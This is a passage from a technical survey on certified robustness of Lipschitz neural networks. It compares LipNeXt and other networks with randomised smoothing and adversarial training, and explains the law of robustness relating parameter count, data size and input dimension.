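Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt, their convolution-free design from January 2026, with EMMA. They compared it with earlier networks on CIFAR-10, all without artificially generated training images:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
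|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 18 | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| CPL | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

The ranking depends on the radius. At 36/255 the larger LipNeXt is 9.2 points ahead of AOL, but at 108/255 it is 5.7 points behind. AOL classifies fewer images correctly, but at 108/255 it certifies 68% of the ones it gets right, compared with 51% for LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues mention AOL as the only exception to LipNeXt's lead on this dataset, but in their figures SLL is also ahead of LipNeXt at the largest radius.

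This does not show that AOL's layers are better suited to large radii, because the networks were trained with different losses and the temperature experiment above produced the same kind of crossing with a single design. Béthune and colleagues recommend comparing whole trade-off curves, since one training run gives only one point on a curve.

For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of two target radii and set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the target. The LiResNet and LipNeXt rows use no generated images.

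| Network | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | CRA at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | CRA at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

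Training the two-billion-parameter design for radius 1 instead of 36/255 lowered clean accuracy by 16 percentage points, and the network could certify only 22.4% of the images at radius 1. Even at the smaller radius, clean accuracy is far below that of ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which exceeds 80%.

### Larger networks and more data

Earlier Lipschitz networks gained little from extra parameters. To test whether LipNeXt does better, Hu and colleagues trained versions of different sizes on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with a target radius of 1. At a depth of 32 blocks, raising the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels increased CRA from 22.9% to 30.0% and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. The parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width, so CRA rose by a little under two points per doubling of parameters.

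Increasing depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 16 to 64 blocks raised CRA from 24.7% to 26.9%, and 128 blocks gave 26.8%. With the parameter count fixed at one billion, CRA stayed between 28.6% and 30.0% for depths from 8 to 128 blocks and was highest at 32.

On CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, size can hurt. The larger LipNeXt in the table above beats the smaller one at 36/255 but is 2.6 points worse at 108/255. As they scaled the network further, Hu and colleagues saw clean accuracy keep rising while CRA fell. They attribute this to *robust overfitting*, meaning that the margins on the training images no longer carry over to new ones. Adding images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, largely removed the problem:

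| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million, original images | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 256 million, with generated images | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| 512 million, with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The generated images added 3.2 points of clean accuracy but 11.6 points of CRA at the largest radius, enough to exceed AOL's 49.0%. They also made the choice of layer matter less. Lai and colleagues trained seven other types of Lipschitz network with generated images, and all had a CRA between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255. On ImageNet, generated images brought BRONet within half a point of a LipNeXt model with 23 times as many parameters.

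In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 to measure how the amount of real data affects robustness. They made proportionally more passes over smaller subsets, so that every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified robust accuracy (CRA) at radius 36/255. Extra computation on the same data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

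If each doubling of the training set adds five points, raising CRA from 62% to 90% would take about 2.4 million images, nearly fifty times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. The real number is probably higher, because the curve must flatten as it approaches 100%. Prach and Lampert saw this flattening on MNIST, where the networks were already close to the limit.

### Comparison with randomised smoothing and adversarial training

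Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing are the two leading ways to certify a classifier against Euclidean perturbations, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), which also cites a recent hybrid of the two. Smoothing is well ahead at radius 1 on ImageNet. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 37% of the test images they tried, while LipNeXt, a Lipschitz network with two billion parameters, reached 22.4% in 2026. Hu and colleagues note that later smoothing methods improved further by using diffusion models to remove the added noise before classification.

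Smoothing's certificates can occasionally be false, and they take so much computation that most evaluations cover at most 1,000 images. The sampling error on 500 to 1,000 images is about two percentage points, which is too small to explain a 15-point difference.

The two methods are harder to compare when their certificates use different norms. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that smoothing with uniform noise certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, measured by the sum of absolute changes. The Euclidean length of a perturbation never exceeds this sum, so LipNeXt's Euclidean certificates also hold at the same radius in this norm. They cover only 55.8% of images, even at the smaller radius of 0.42. Uniform smoothing therefore does better for this type of perturbation.

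In the reverse conversion, a radius of 0.5 in the sum of absolute changes guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009. The same results also show that smoothing depends on training the base network on noisy images. Without that training, the certified accuracy of uniform smoothing fell from 69.8% to 10.2%, about the level of guessing among ten classes.

*Adversarial training* searches for a damaging perturbation of each training example and trains the network to classify the perturbed version correctly, but it offers no certificates. Brau and colleagues report that the best such network for CIFAR-10 classified 74% of the test images correctly under attack. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255, which can add up to a Euclidean distance of 1.74, about twelve times 36/255. LipNeXt's certificates at 108/255 cover a change of only about 2/255 in every colour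 value.

Adversarially trained networks thus appear to withstand much larger perturbations, but a stronger attack could lower the 74%, whereas no attack can lower a correctly computed CRA. Training the 74% network also took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its designers estimated that reaching a plateau of about 90% would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many.

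### Language models

The table gives more of Newhouse and colleagues' results with 145-million-parameter transformers on internet text. Accuracy is the share of tokens predicted correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norms at most 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.05 |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 4.13 |
| Weight norms at most 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.57 |
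| Weight norms at most 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.28 |
| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% | 3.28 |

A loss of 5.05 corresponds to the uncertainty of a random choice among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with about 27 for a loss of 3.28. The model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ matched the ordinary model only after training on four times as much text.

The bound rises steeply because the worst cases multiply from layer to layer. With weight norms of at most 1, the network's internal values stay small enough for each block to remain nearly 1-Lipschitz. Larger norms let these values grow, which raises the bound on each attention layer. A bound of 10¹¹⁰ is too large to certify robustness in practice, so the networks in this table with good accuracy have no practical guarantee of it.

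Newhouse and colleagues had more success with a small transformer trained on Shakespeare. With a Lipschitz bound below 2, it predicted 60% of the text correctly and had a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published ordinary model. They caution that the ordinary model may not have been carefully tuned, and the two also differed in size and optimiser. The Shakespeare network has only three layers, so few layers' worst cases are multiplied together.

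These bounds measure a change in a text by the largest root-mean-square change in any single token's vector, so they do not convert directly into the certified radii of image classifiers. Replacing one word can be a large change in this norm, so even a bound of 2 may not protect a prediction against a one-word edit.

### What accounts for the lost accuracy

The Lipschitz constraint alone does not explain why certified networks are less accurate. Prach and Lampert built a single 1-Lipschitz design that reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% CRA on CIFAR-10, depending on the loss. The clean accuracy is comparable to an ordinary convolutional network's, so the constraint did not prevent good accuracy. However, they could not obtain high accuracy with large margins on new images.

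On training images, 1-Lipschitz networks could achieve both high accuracy and certified robustness. After 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, a plain 1-Lipschitz network classified almost every CIFAR-10 training image correctly with a certified radius of at least 1, but it performed much worse on test images at every radius. The contrast was even starker when Béthune and colleagues fitted random labels on CIFAR-100. They obtained certificates of at least 36/255 for 91% of the training images, while test accuracy stayed at 1%, the level of guessing.

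So the difficulty seems to lie in generalisation, and Prach and Lampert constructed a case where this can be proved. Each input has 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each 1 or −1 at random, the label is an unknown function of them, and the last coordinate equals the label times a tiny number δ. A linear classifier that uses only the last coordinate is always right on unperturbed inputs, but a perturbation of size δ can set that coordinate to zero. A robust classifier exists, because the first 22 coordinates determine the label. Learning it requires learning the label for each of the 2²² (about four million) combinations of those coordinates. A sample of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of them, so any learner's robust accuracy, averaged over the possible label functions, is below 51%.

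Unlike the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, this one has a perfectly accurate and robust classifier, but finding it requires many examples.

CIFAR-10 partly resembles this construction. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. An ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy after they removed the top 512 directions, which left about 2% of the variance. A robust classifier cannot rely on such faint signals. The top 16 directions hold 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them alone reached only 43% test accuracy.

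The next experiment used images that kept the 16 strongest directions and the faint ones but left out those in between. An ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on these images, while robust accuracy was only 35%. This fits the explanation that robust training must rely on features that take more examples to learn.

The near-perfect fit to the training images does not necessarily contradict Lai and colleagues' argument that Lipschitz networks lack capacity. Prach and Lampert claim only that capacity is sufficient for the present amount of data, and they expect larger networks to help once there is much more. LipNeXt's results are consistent with this. A larger network lowered CRA at the larger radii when trained with the original CIFAR-10 images, whereas doubling the parameters raised CRA at all three radii when generated images were used. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images,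 CRA was still rising at the largest width tested, so network size probably remains a limit there.

Optimisation seems to matter less on CIFAR-10, at least among methods that already work. Removing either of LipNeXt's two techniques for stabilising training lowered CRA at 36/255 by less than one point, whereas adding generated images raised it by six. The optimiser can have a larger effect on the Lipschitz bound, as it did for Newhouse and colleagues' two small CIFAR-10 classifiers. Both had a clean accuracy of about 45%, but the one with the smaller bound lost less accuracy as attacks grew stronger.

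No comparable experiments separate these causes for ImageNet or language models. A tighter bound on attention might show that an accurate transformer language model is much less sensitive than a bound of 10²⁶⁴ allows, or that it does need steep slopes.

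## Why fitting noisy data smoothly takes more parameters

Fitting n numbers usually takes about n adjustable parameters, because each number supplies one equation. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting n noisy labels smoothly needs about nd parameters, where d is the dimension of the inputs and "smoothly" means that the fit's Lipschitz constant stays bounded.

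Their theorem, the *law of robustness*, assumes labels between −1 and 1 that the input only partly determines. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known. No function has an expected squared error below σ², so a function with a training error of σ² − ε has fitted some of the noise. Now take a family of functions with p parameters of moderate size, and inputs of typical length 1 whose distribution satisfies a condition called isoperimetry. With high probability over the sample, every function in the family that fits this well has

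$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \text{order of}\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

in the Euclidean norm, up to logarithmic factors.

For a dataset the size of MNIST, with n = 60,000 and d = 784, the square root takes these values:

| Parameters p | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 60,000 (p = n) | 28 |
| 600,000 | 8.9 |
| 4.7 million | 3.2 |
| 47 million (p = nd) | 1 |

With p = n, roughly the minimum for fitting the labels at all, the bound is of order √d. It falls to a constant only when p reaches nd.

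### Isoperimetry

A distribution on $\mathbb{R}^d$ satisfies *isoperimetry* with constant c if every bounded L-Lipschitz function f obeys

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\ \le\ 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\Big)\quad\text{for every } t\ge 0.$$

If c is near 1, f differs from its average by at most a few multiples of L/√d on almost all inputs. For L = 1 and d = 784, L/√d is about 0.036.

On the unit sphere in d dimensions, for example, the first coordinate of a point ranges from −1 to 1, but its standard deviation is only 1/√d. If a set covers half of a high-dimensional sphere, nearly every other point lies within a few multiples of 1/√d of it. An L-Lipschitz function that is at most 0 on half the sphere is therefore at most a few multiples of L/√d at nearly every other point.

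Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d per coordinate satisfy isoperimetry, and so do uniform inputs on a hypercube of diameter 1. A Gaussian plus a small independent vector also satisfies it. The condition holds on surfaces with enough positive curvature too, with the surface's dimension in place of d. This could matter for images, which probably lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the number of pixels. The theorem also allows the data to form separate clusters, as long as each cluster satisfies isoperimetry and the number of clusters is small compared with nε².

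### The proof

The argument is shortest when fair coin flips choose the labels ±1 and f has to match them exactly.

1. Fix one L-Lipschitz function f, and suppose its average is at most 0. (Otherwise, exchange the roles of 1 and −1.) Then f(x) = 1 requires a deviation of at least 1 from the average, which has probability at most $2e^{-d/(2cL^2)}$.
2. About half of the n labels are 1, and the inputs are independent. The probability that f matches all the labels is therefore about exp(−nd/L²), leaving out constants in the exponent.
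3. For N such functions, the union bound gives a probability of at most exp(log N − nd/L²) that any of them fits. This is tiny unless L is at least of order √(nd/log N).
4. A grid of parameter values approximates a family with p bounded parameters by finitely many functions, and log N is then of order p up to a logarithm.

Let $z_i$ be the noise in the i-th label. Bubeck and Sellke show that if a function $f$ fits the data approximately, with training error σ² − ε, then the average of $z_if(x_i)$ is at least ε/4, except on unlikely samples. Under isoperimetry, an L-Lipschitz function is nearly constant and so barely correlates with the noise, which means the same union bound applies.

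Even without a smoothness requirement, a fixed function matches n coin-flip labels with probability only $2^{-n}$, so a family of N functions needs log N of order n to fit them. The Lipschitz bound raises the number of bits needed per label from about one to about d/L².

Peter (2026) proves in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* that fitting the data to ε below the noise level takes at least order nε² parameters, up to a logarithmic factor, however steep the functions are. Because any such fit needs this many parameters, the law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L never exceeds order √d.

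### Why nd parameters are enough

On the unit sphere, random points are typically about √2 apart. If n grows only polynomially with d, all pairs are at least 1 apart with overwhelming probability. By the extension theorems, some 2-Lipschitz function then fits any labels between −1 and 1. A sum of bumps is one such function:

$$f(x)=\sum_i y_i\max\big(0,\ 1-2\|x-x_i\|\big).$$

The bumps don't overlap, so f is 2-Lipschitz. Each of the n bumps takes d coordinates and a height to describe, so f takes n(d + 1) parameters, which matches the law. Almost every sample has a smooth fit, but a small family of functions cannot contain a smooth fit for each of those samples.

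To use fewer parameters, we can first project the inputs onto a fixed k-dimensional subspace and place the bumps there. Each centre then takes k numbers, so p is about nk. The projection multiplies typical distances by √(k/d), so the bumps must be steeper by a factor of √(d/k), which equals √(nd/p). With d = 1,000 and k = 40, the function needs 1/25 as many parameters and is about five times as steep. Bubeck and Sellke point out that this works whenever k is at least of order log n. The law therefore gives the right trade-off from p ≈ n log n to p ≈ nd.

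### The law as a generalisation bound

A fit that is ε below the noise level has a generalisation gap of at least ε, because its expected error on new data is at least σ². Any upper bound on the gap therefore limits such fits. For N functions that are L-Lipschitz with values between −1 and 1, Bubeck and Sellke bound the Rademacher complexity by the larger of two terms, of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad L\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{nd}}.$$

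Massart's lemma alone gives a bound of order √(log N/n). Under isoperimetry, each function has a root-mean-square size of only about L/√d once we subtract its average, which multiplies the bound by L/√d. The averages are constants and add the 1/√n term. Setting the other term, L√(log N/(nd)), to at least ε, with log N ≈ p, gives the law L ≳ ε√(nd/p) again.

For a family with a million parameters, L = 1, and the sample size and input dimension of MNIST, the bound without isoperimetry is about 4.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is too large to constrain losses between 0 and 1. With isoperimetry, the bound is about 0.15. This form of the result also covers every bounded Lipschitz loss, not only squared error.

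### Noise, weights and the global constant

If the labels contain no noise, the target may be smooth, and a family of functions that includes it can fit every sample with few parameters. Real labels do contain errors, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets are wrong. But a learner need not fit these errors. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level would avoid the law, and cite 2020 experiments by Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter in support.

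The law also requires bounded parameters, because a single unbounded number can select a function from an enormous list. Bubeck and Sellke show this with a three-layer network. The coordinate hyperplanes cut the sphere into $2^d$ cells, which can be labelled ±1 in $2^{2^d}$ ways. After they remove thin strips along the cell borders, each labelling extends to a function with a Lipschitz constant of order $d^{3/2}$. A special activation lets one network compute all these functions, with a single parameter determining which one. If n is at most $2^d/100$, most random inputs are alone in their cells, so some value of the parameter fits at least three quarters of the labels. With p = 1 and n near that limit, the law would require an exponentially large Lipschitz constant, which this network does not have.

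That parameter can be as large as $2^{2^d}$, so its digits hold one bit per cell. The exact law has p·log(WJ/ε) in place of p, where W is the width of the parameter range and J bounds how fast the function changes with its parameters. With a parameter this large, the logarithm alone exceeds n, and the law no longer rules out the fit.

For ordinary networks of depth D, the logarithm of J grows in proportion to D, which weakens the bound to order √(nd/(Dp)). This weakening nearly disappears if the product of the layer norms grows at most polynomially, as it does in networks made of 1-Lipschitz layers. If a large network is compressed so that only s of its p weights are non-zero, s·log p replaces p in the bound, so the compressed network gains at most a logarithmic factor from the size of the original.

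The law's most important limitation in practice may be that L is the steepest slope anywhere. A small model that fits noise must be steep somewhere, but possibly only where new inputs almost never fall. In the bump construction with n = 60,000 and d = 784, the bumps together cover less than a $10^{-120}$ share of the sphere and f is zero everywhere else, so its average squared gradient is negligible. Bubeck and Sellke accordingly note that no such law holds for the average squared gradient.

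### Two-layer networks with arbitrary weights

The law began as a conjecture by Sébastien Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj about networks with one hidden layer. They conjectured that any such network with m hidden neurons that fits n generic data points has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m). The network has about md parameters, so this bound agrees with √(nd/p). Unlike the general theorem, the conjecture allows weights of any size.

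*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise linear activation. Because the weights are unbounded, no finite grid can cover their possible values, so Shmalo counts the functions instead of the weights.

Each ReLU neuron creates a kink along one hyperplane. If several neurons share a hyperplane, their kinks can cancel. For example, 1,000·max(0, t) − 999·max(0, t) equals max(0, t). After we merge these neurons, the remaining kinks cannot cancel, because most points on one hyperplane lie on none of the others. An L-Lipschitz function can change its slope by at most 2L across a kink, which bounds every remaining coefficient. A smooth two-layer network with very large weights therefore computes the same function as one with moderate weights, so the usual counting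 argument applies.

The argument depends on kinks in the activation function, so for most widths the question remains open when the activation is smooth. Shmalo also constructs a two-layer ReLU network with 2n neurons that fits well-separated points in high dimension while keeping L constant. Ordinary networks can therefore achieve the low L that the trade-off allows.

### Data without isoperimetry

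The factor d can disappear for other distributions. Suppose each input is one of d orthogonal unit vectors, all equally likely. These vectors are √2 apart, so any assignment of values between −1 and 1 is √2-Lipschitz. If we divide the vectors into 10n equal groups before seeing the data and give each group one adjustable value, about 90% of the examples in a sample of n will have a group to themselves. So 10n parameters can fit most of the noise with L = √2, however large d is.

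Wu and colleagues proved two lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant that hold for every distribution on the unit ball. The first, for families with bounded parameters, is of order ε√(n/p). Because it lacks the factor of d found in the law for isoperimetric data, they conclude that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for a smooth fit. That many is enough for the orthogonal vectors, but a weaker lower bound doesn't prove that it is enough in general, and the stronger law still applies to isoperimetric data.

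The first bound also adds almost nothing. Peter's result implies that p is at least of order nε² whenever a fit exists, and substituting this into the bound leaves only a constant. With the constants from the two papers, the resulting lower bound on L is at most about 1, and any function that takes both values −1 and 1 on a ball of diameter 2 already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. Wu and colleagues present the bound as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for moderate weights, but they state the conjecture in terms of parameters instead of neurons, which weakens it by a factor of √d.

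The second bound, of order $\varepsilon n^{1/d}$, holds for any number of parameters. It follows from the $n^{-1/d}$ rate for the class of all Lipschitz functions, and it arises because n points in a d-dimensional ball cannot all be far apart. It matters only if n is exponentially large in d. For a million examples in three dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ is 100, while for MNIST's n and d it is 1.014.

Wu and colleagues infer that large datasets can hurt robustness, and suggest using fewer examples or adding dimensions. That advice makes sense only for a learner that has to fit the noise. In the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, more training data improved certified robustness.

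*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) extends the second bound to errors under attack. If an L-Lipschitz function fits random ±1 labels exactly, a perturbation of size ρ changes its output by at most Lρ, so its squared training error under attack is at most (Lρ)². Its error on new data is at least 1. The generalisation gap therefore stays large when Lρ is small, and the lower bound on L is again of order $n^{1/d}$.

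An assumption intermediate between the Gaussian-like case and no assumption at all allows distributions with heavier tails, for which the probability of a large deviation falls only exponentially. Peter proves that the original law still holds for these distributions as long as p, multiplied by its logarithmic factor, is at most 61n. For larger families, the guaranteed bound drops to order n√d/p, a form that Bubeck and Sellke had already mentioned, which would allow a constant L with about n√d parameters instead of nd. Peter also constructs an example with independent Laplace-distributed coordinates that attains this weaker bound, so the drop is unavoidable, at least for extremely large families.

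### Other losses and classifiers

Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence*, extend the law to Bregman divergences, which are essentially the losses for which the best prediction is the average label given the input. These include cross-entropy, the loss usually used to train classifiers. With K classes, their lower bound on L is of order (ε/K)√(nd/p). The proof requires every class to have at least some fixed positive probability at every input, so even a clear photograph of a cat must have some chance of being labeled "truck".

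The factor K weakens the result because it reduces the number of parameters that the bound requires for a constant L by a factor of K², which is a million for 1,000 classes. It is unclear whether this weakening is inherent to the problem or only an artifact of the proof.

Since rescaling a classifier's scores changes L but no prediction, von Berg and colleagues replace L with *class stability*, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Let p be the logarithm of the number of classifiers in a finite family. If a classifier's training error is ε below the lowest error that any member of the family achieves on new data, then its class stability is at most of order

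$$\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

apart from a term of order 1/√d. With p = n, the boundary is on average only about 1/√d away, and a constant distance again requires p of order nd. The proof applies isoperimetry to the signed distance to the boundary, which is 1-Lipschitz.

Families with continuous parameters need a different measure. The scores w·tanh(x) with w = 0.001 and w = −0.001 are almost identical, yet they give opposite predictions everywhere except at 0. Both have the same class stability, because the boundary of each is the single point 0. For such families, von Berg and colleagues use the average margin divided by the Lipschitz constant of the score, and obtain a law of the same form.

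Class stability is an average over new inputs, so it can be high even when small changes to the training inputs can reverse their predictions. For example, suppose a classifier on the sphere returns −1 except within 0.01 of a positive training input. It fits random labels perfectly, and a typical new input is at least 1 away from its boundary. But a change slightly larger than 0.01 can reverse the prediction at any positive training input.

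Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks, with four or eight hidden layers of up to 2,048 neurons each, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They kept networks that reached at least 99% training accuracy and attacked each input at increasing radii until the prediction changed. Class stability rose with width and then levelled off. Networks with step-function neurons, which are not Lipschitz, showed the same dependence on width on MNIST.

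The rise agrees with the law but is a weak test of it, because even the largest fully connected CIFAR-10 network has only about 36 million parameters. The threshold, nd, is about 154 million, so none of the networks reaches it unless the data have a lower effective dimension. The law also doesn't explain why the measured stability levelled off, since its upper limit on stability keeps rising with p. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the networks were approaching the best classifier available to their architecture, although test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only around 50%.

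They also trained networks on synthetic 784-dimensional Gaussian data. At low variance, stability rose with width and levelled off as before, but at high variance it fell for the widest networks. They connect this to weaker isoperimetry. But raising the variance only multiplies all the inputs by a constant, which changes the stability and the law's limit on it by the same factor. The difference more likely comes from how training responds to the scale of the inputs.

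### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". They replaced the number of pixels with an effective dimension, which they put between 15 and 150 for MNIST. Multiplying this dimension by MNIST's 60,000 training images gives about 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters.

For comparison, Bubeck and Sellke used adversarially trained digit classifiers from a 2018 study by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke judge their estimate far more accurate than the classical rule p ≈ n, and this holds if the threshold is near 3 million. But the jump at 200,000 is slightly closer to n = 60,000 than to the lower end of their range. The experiments also measured test accuracy under changes in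 the maximum norm, while the law concerns training error and the Euclidean norm.

For ImageNet, they used 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the 200,000 values in an image. This gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, compared with 10⁸ to 10⁹ in the robustly trained networks of the time. They raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models were missing simply because networks were too small.

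The estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension and the number of training images. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a measured effective dimension of about 40 for ImageNet, which would lower the estimate to about 6 × 10⁸ parameters. Models of that size existed in 2021. The usual ImageNet benchmark has only about 1.3 million training images, not 14 million, so with an effective dimension of 2,000 it would require about 2.6 billion parameters.

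The largest LipNeXt model is now close to that size. Its certified accuracy at radius 1 is still low, although accuracy rises with width. This doesn't contradict the law, which gives a minimum number of parameters but doesn't guarantee that a model with that many will be robust. But it makes size alone a less likely explanation for the low accuracy. Wu and colleagues state that models with 10⁶ parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10 and that 10⁷ to 10⁸ are enough for ImageNet, but they name no experiments for these figures.

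On CIFAR-10, 1-Lipschitz networks can already fit the training images with large certified radii. The difficulty is generalising to new images, which the law cannot explain because it concerns only the fit to the training data.

All these estimates also leave out the constants. In Peter's version of the theorem, the lower bound on L is (ε/512)·√(nd/(cQ)), where Q is p times its logarithmic factor, plus a small term. With MNIST's n and d, c = 1 and ε = 1, this forces L ≥ 1 only for models with fewer than 50 parameters. Peter doesn't claim the constants are the best possible, and the true threshold may be far higher. But the theorem as proved supports only the scaling with n, d and p, not a particular number of parameters for a real dataset.

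Whether nd parameters are enough depends on the model. Peter cites a 2023 analysis by Simone Bombari and colleagues of two simplified kinds of network. In the first, training changes only the last layer and leaves the others random. The fitted function stays sensitive to small input changes however large the network is. The second is a linear approximation to training all the weights. With a suitable activation function, it reaches the robustness that the law allows once p is of order nd.
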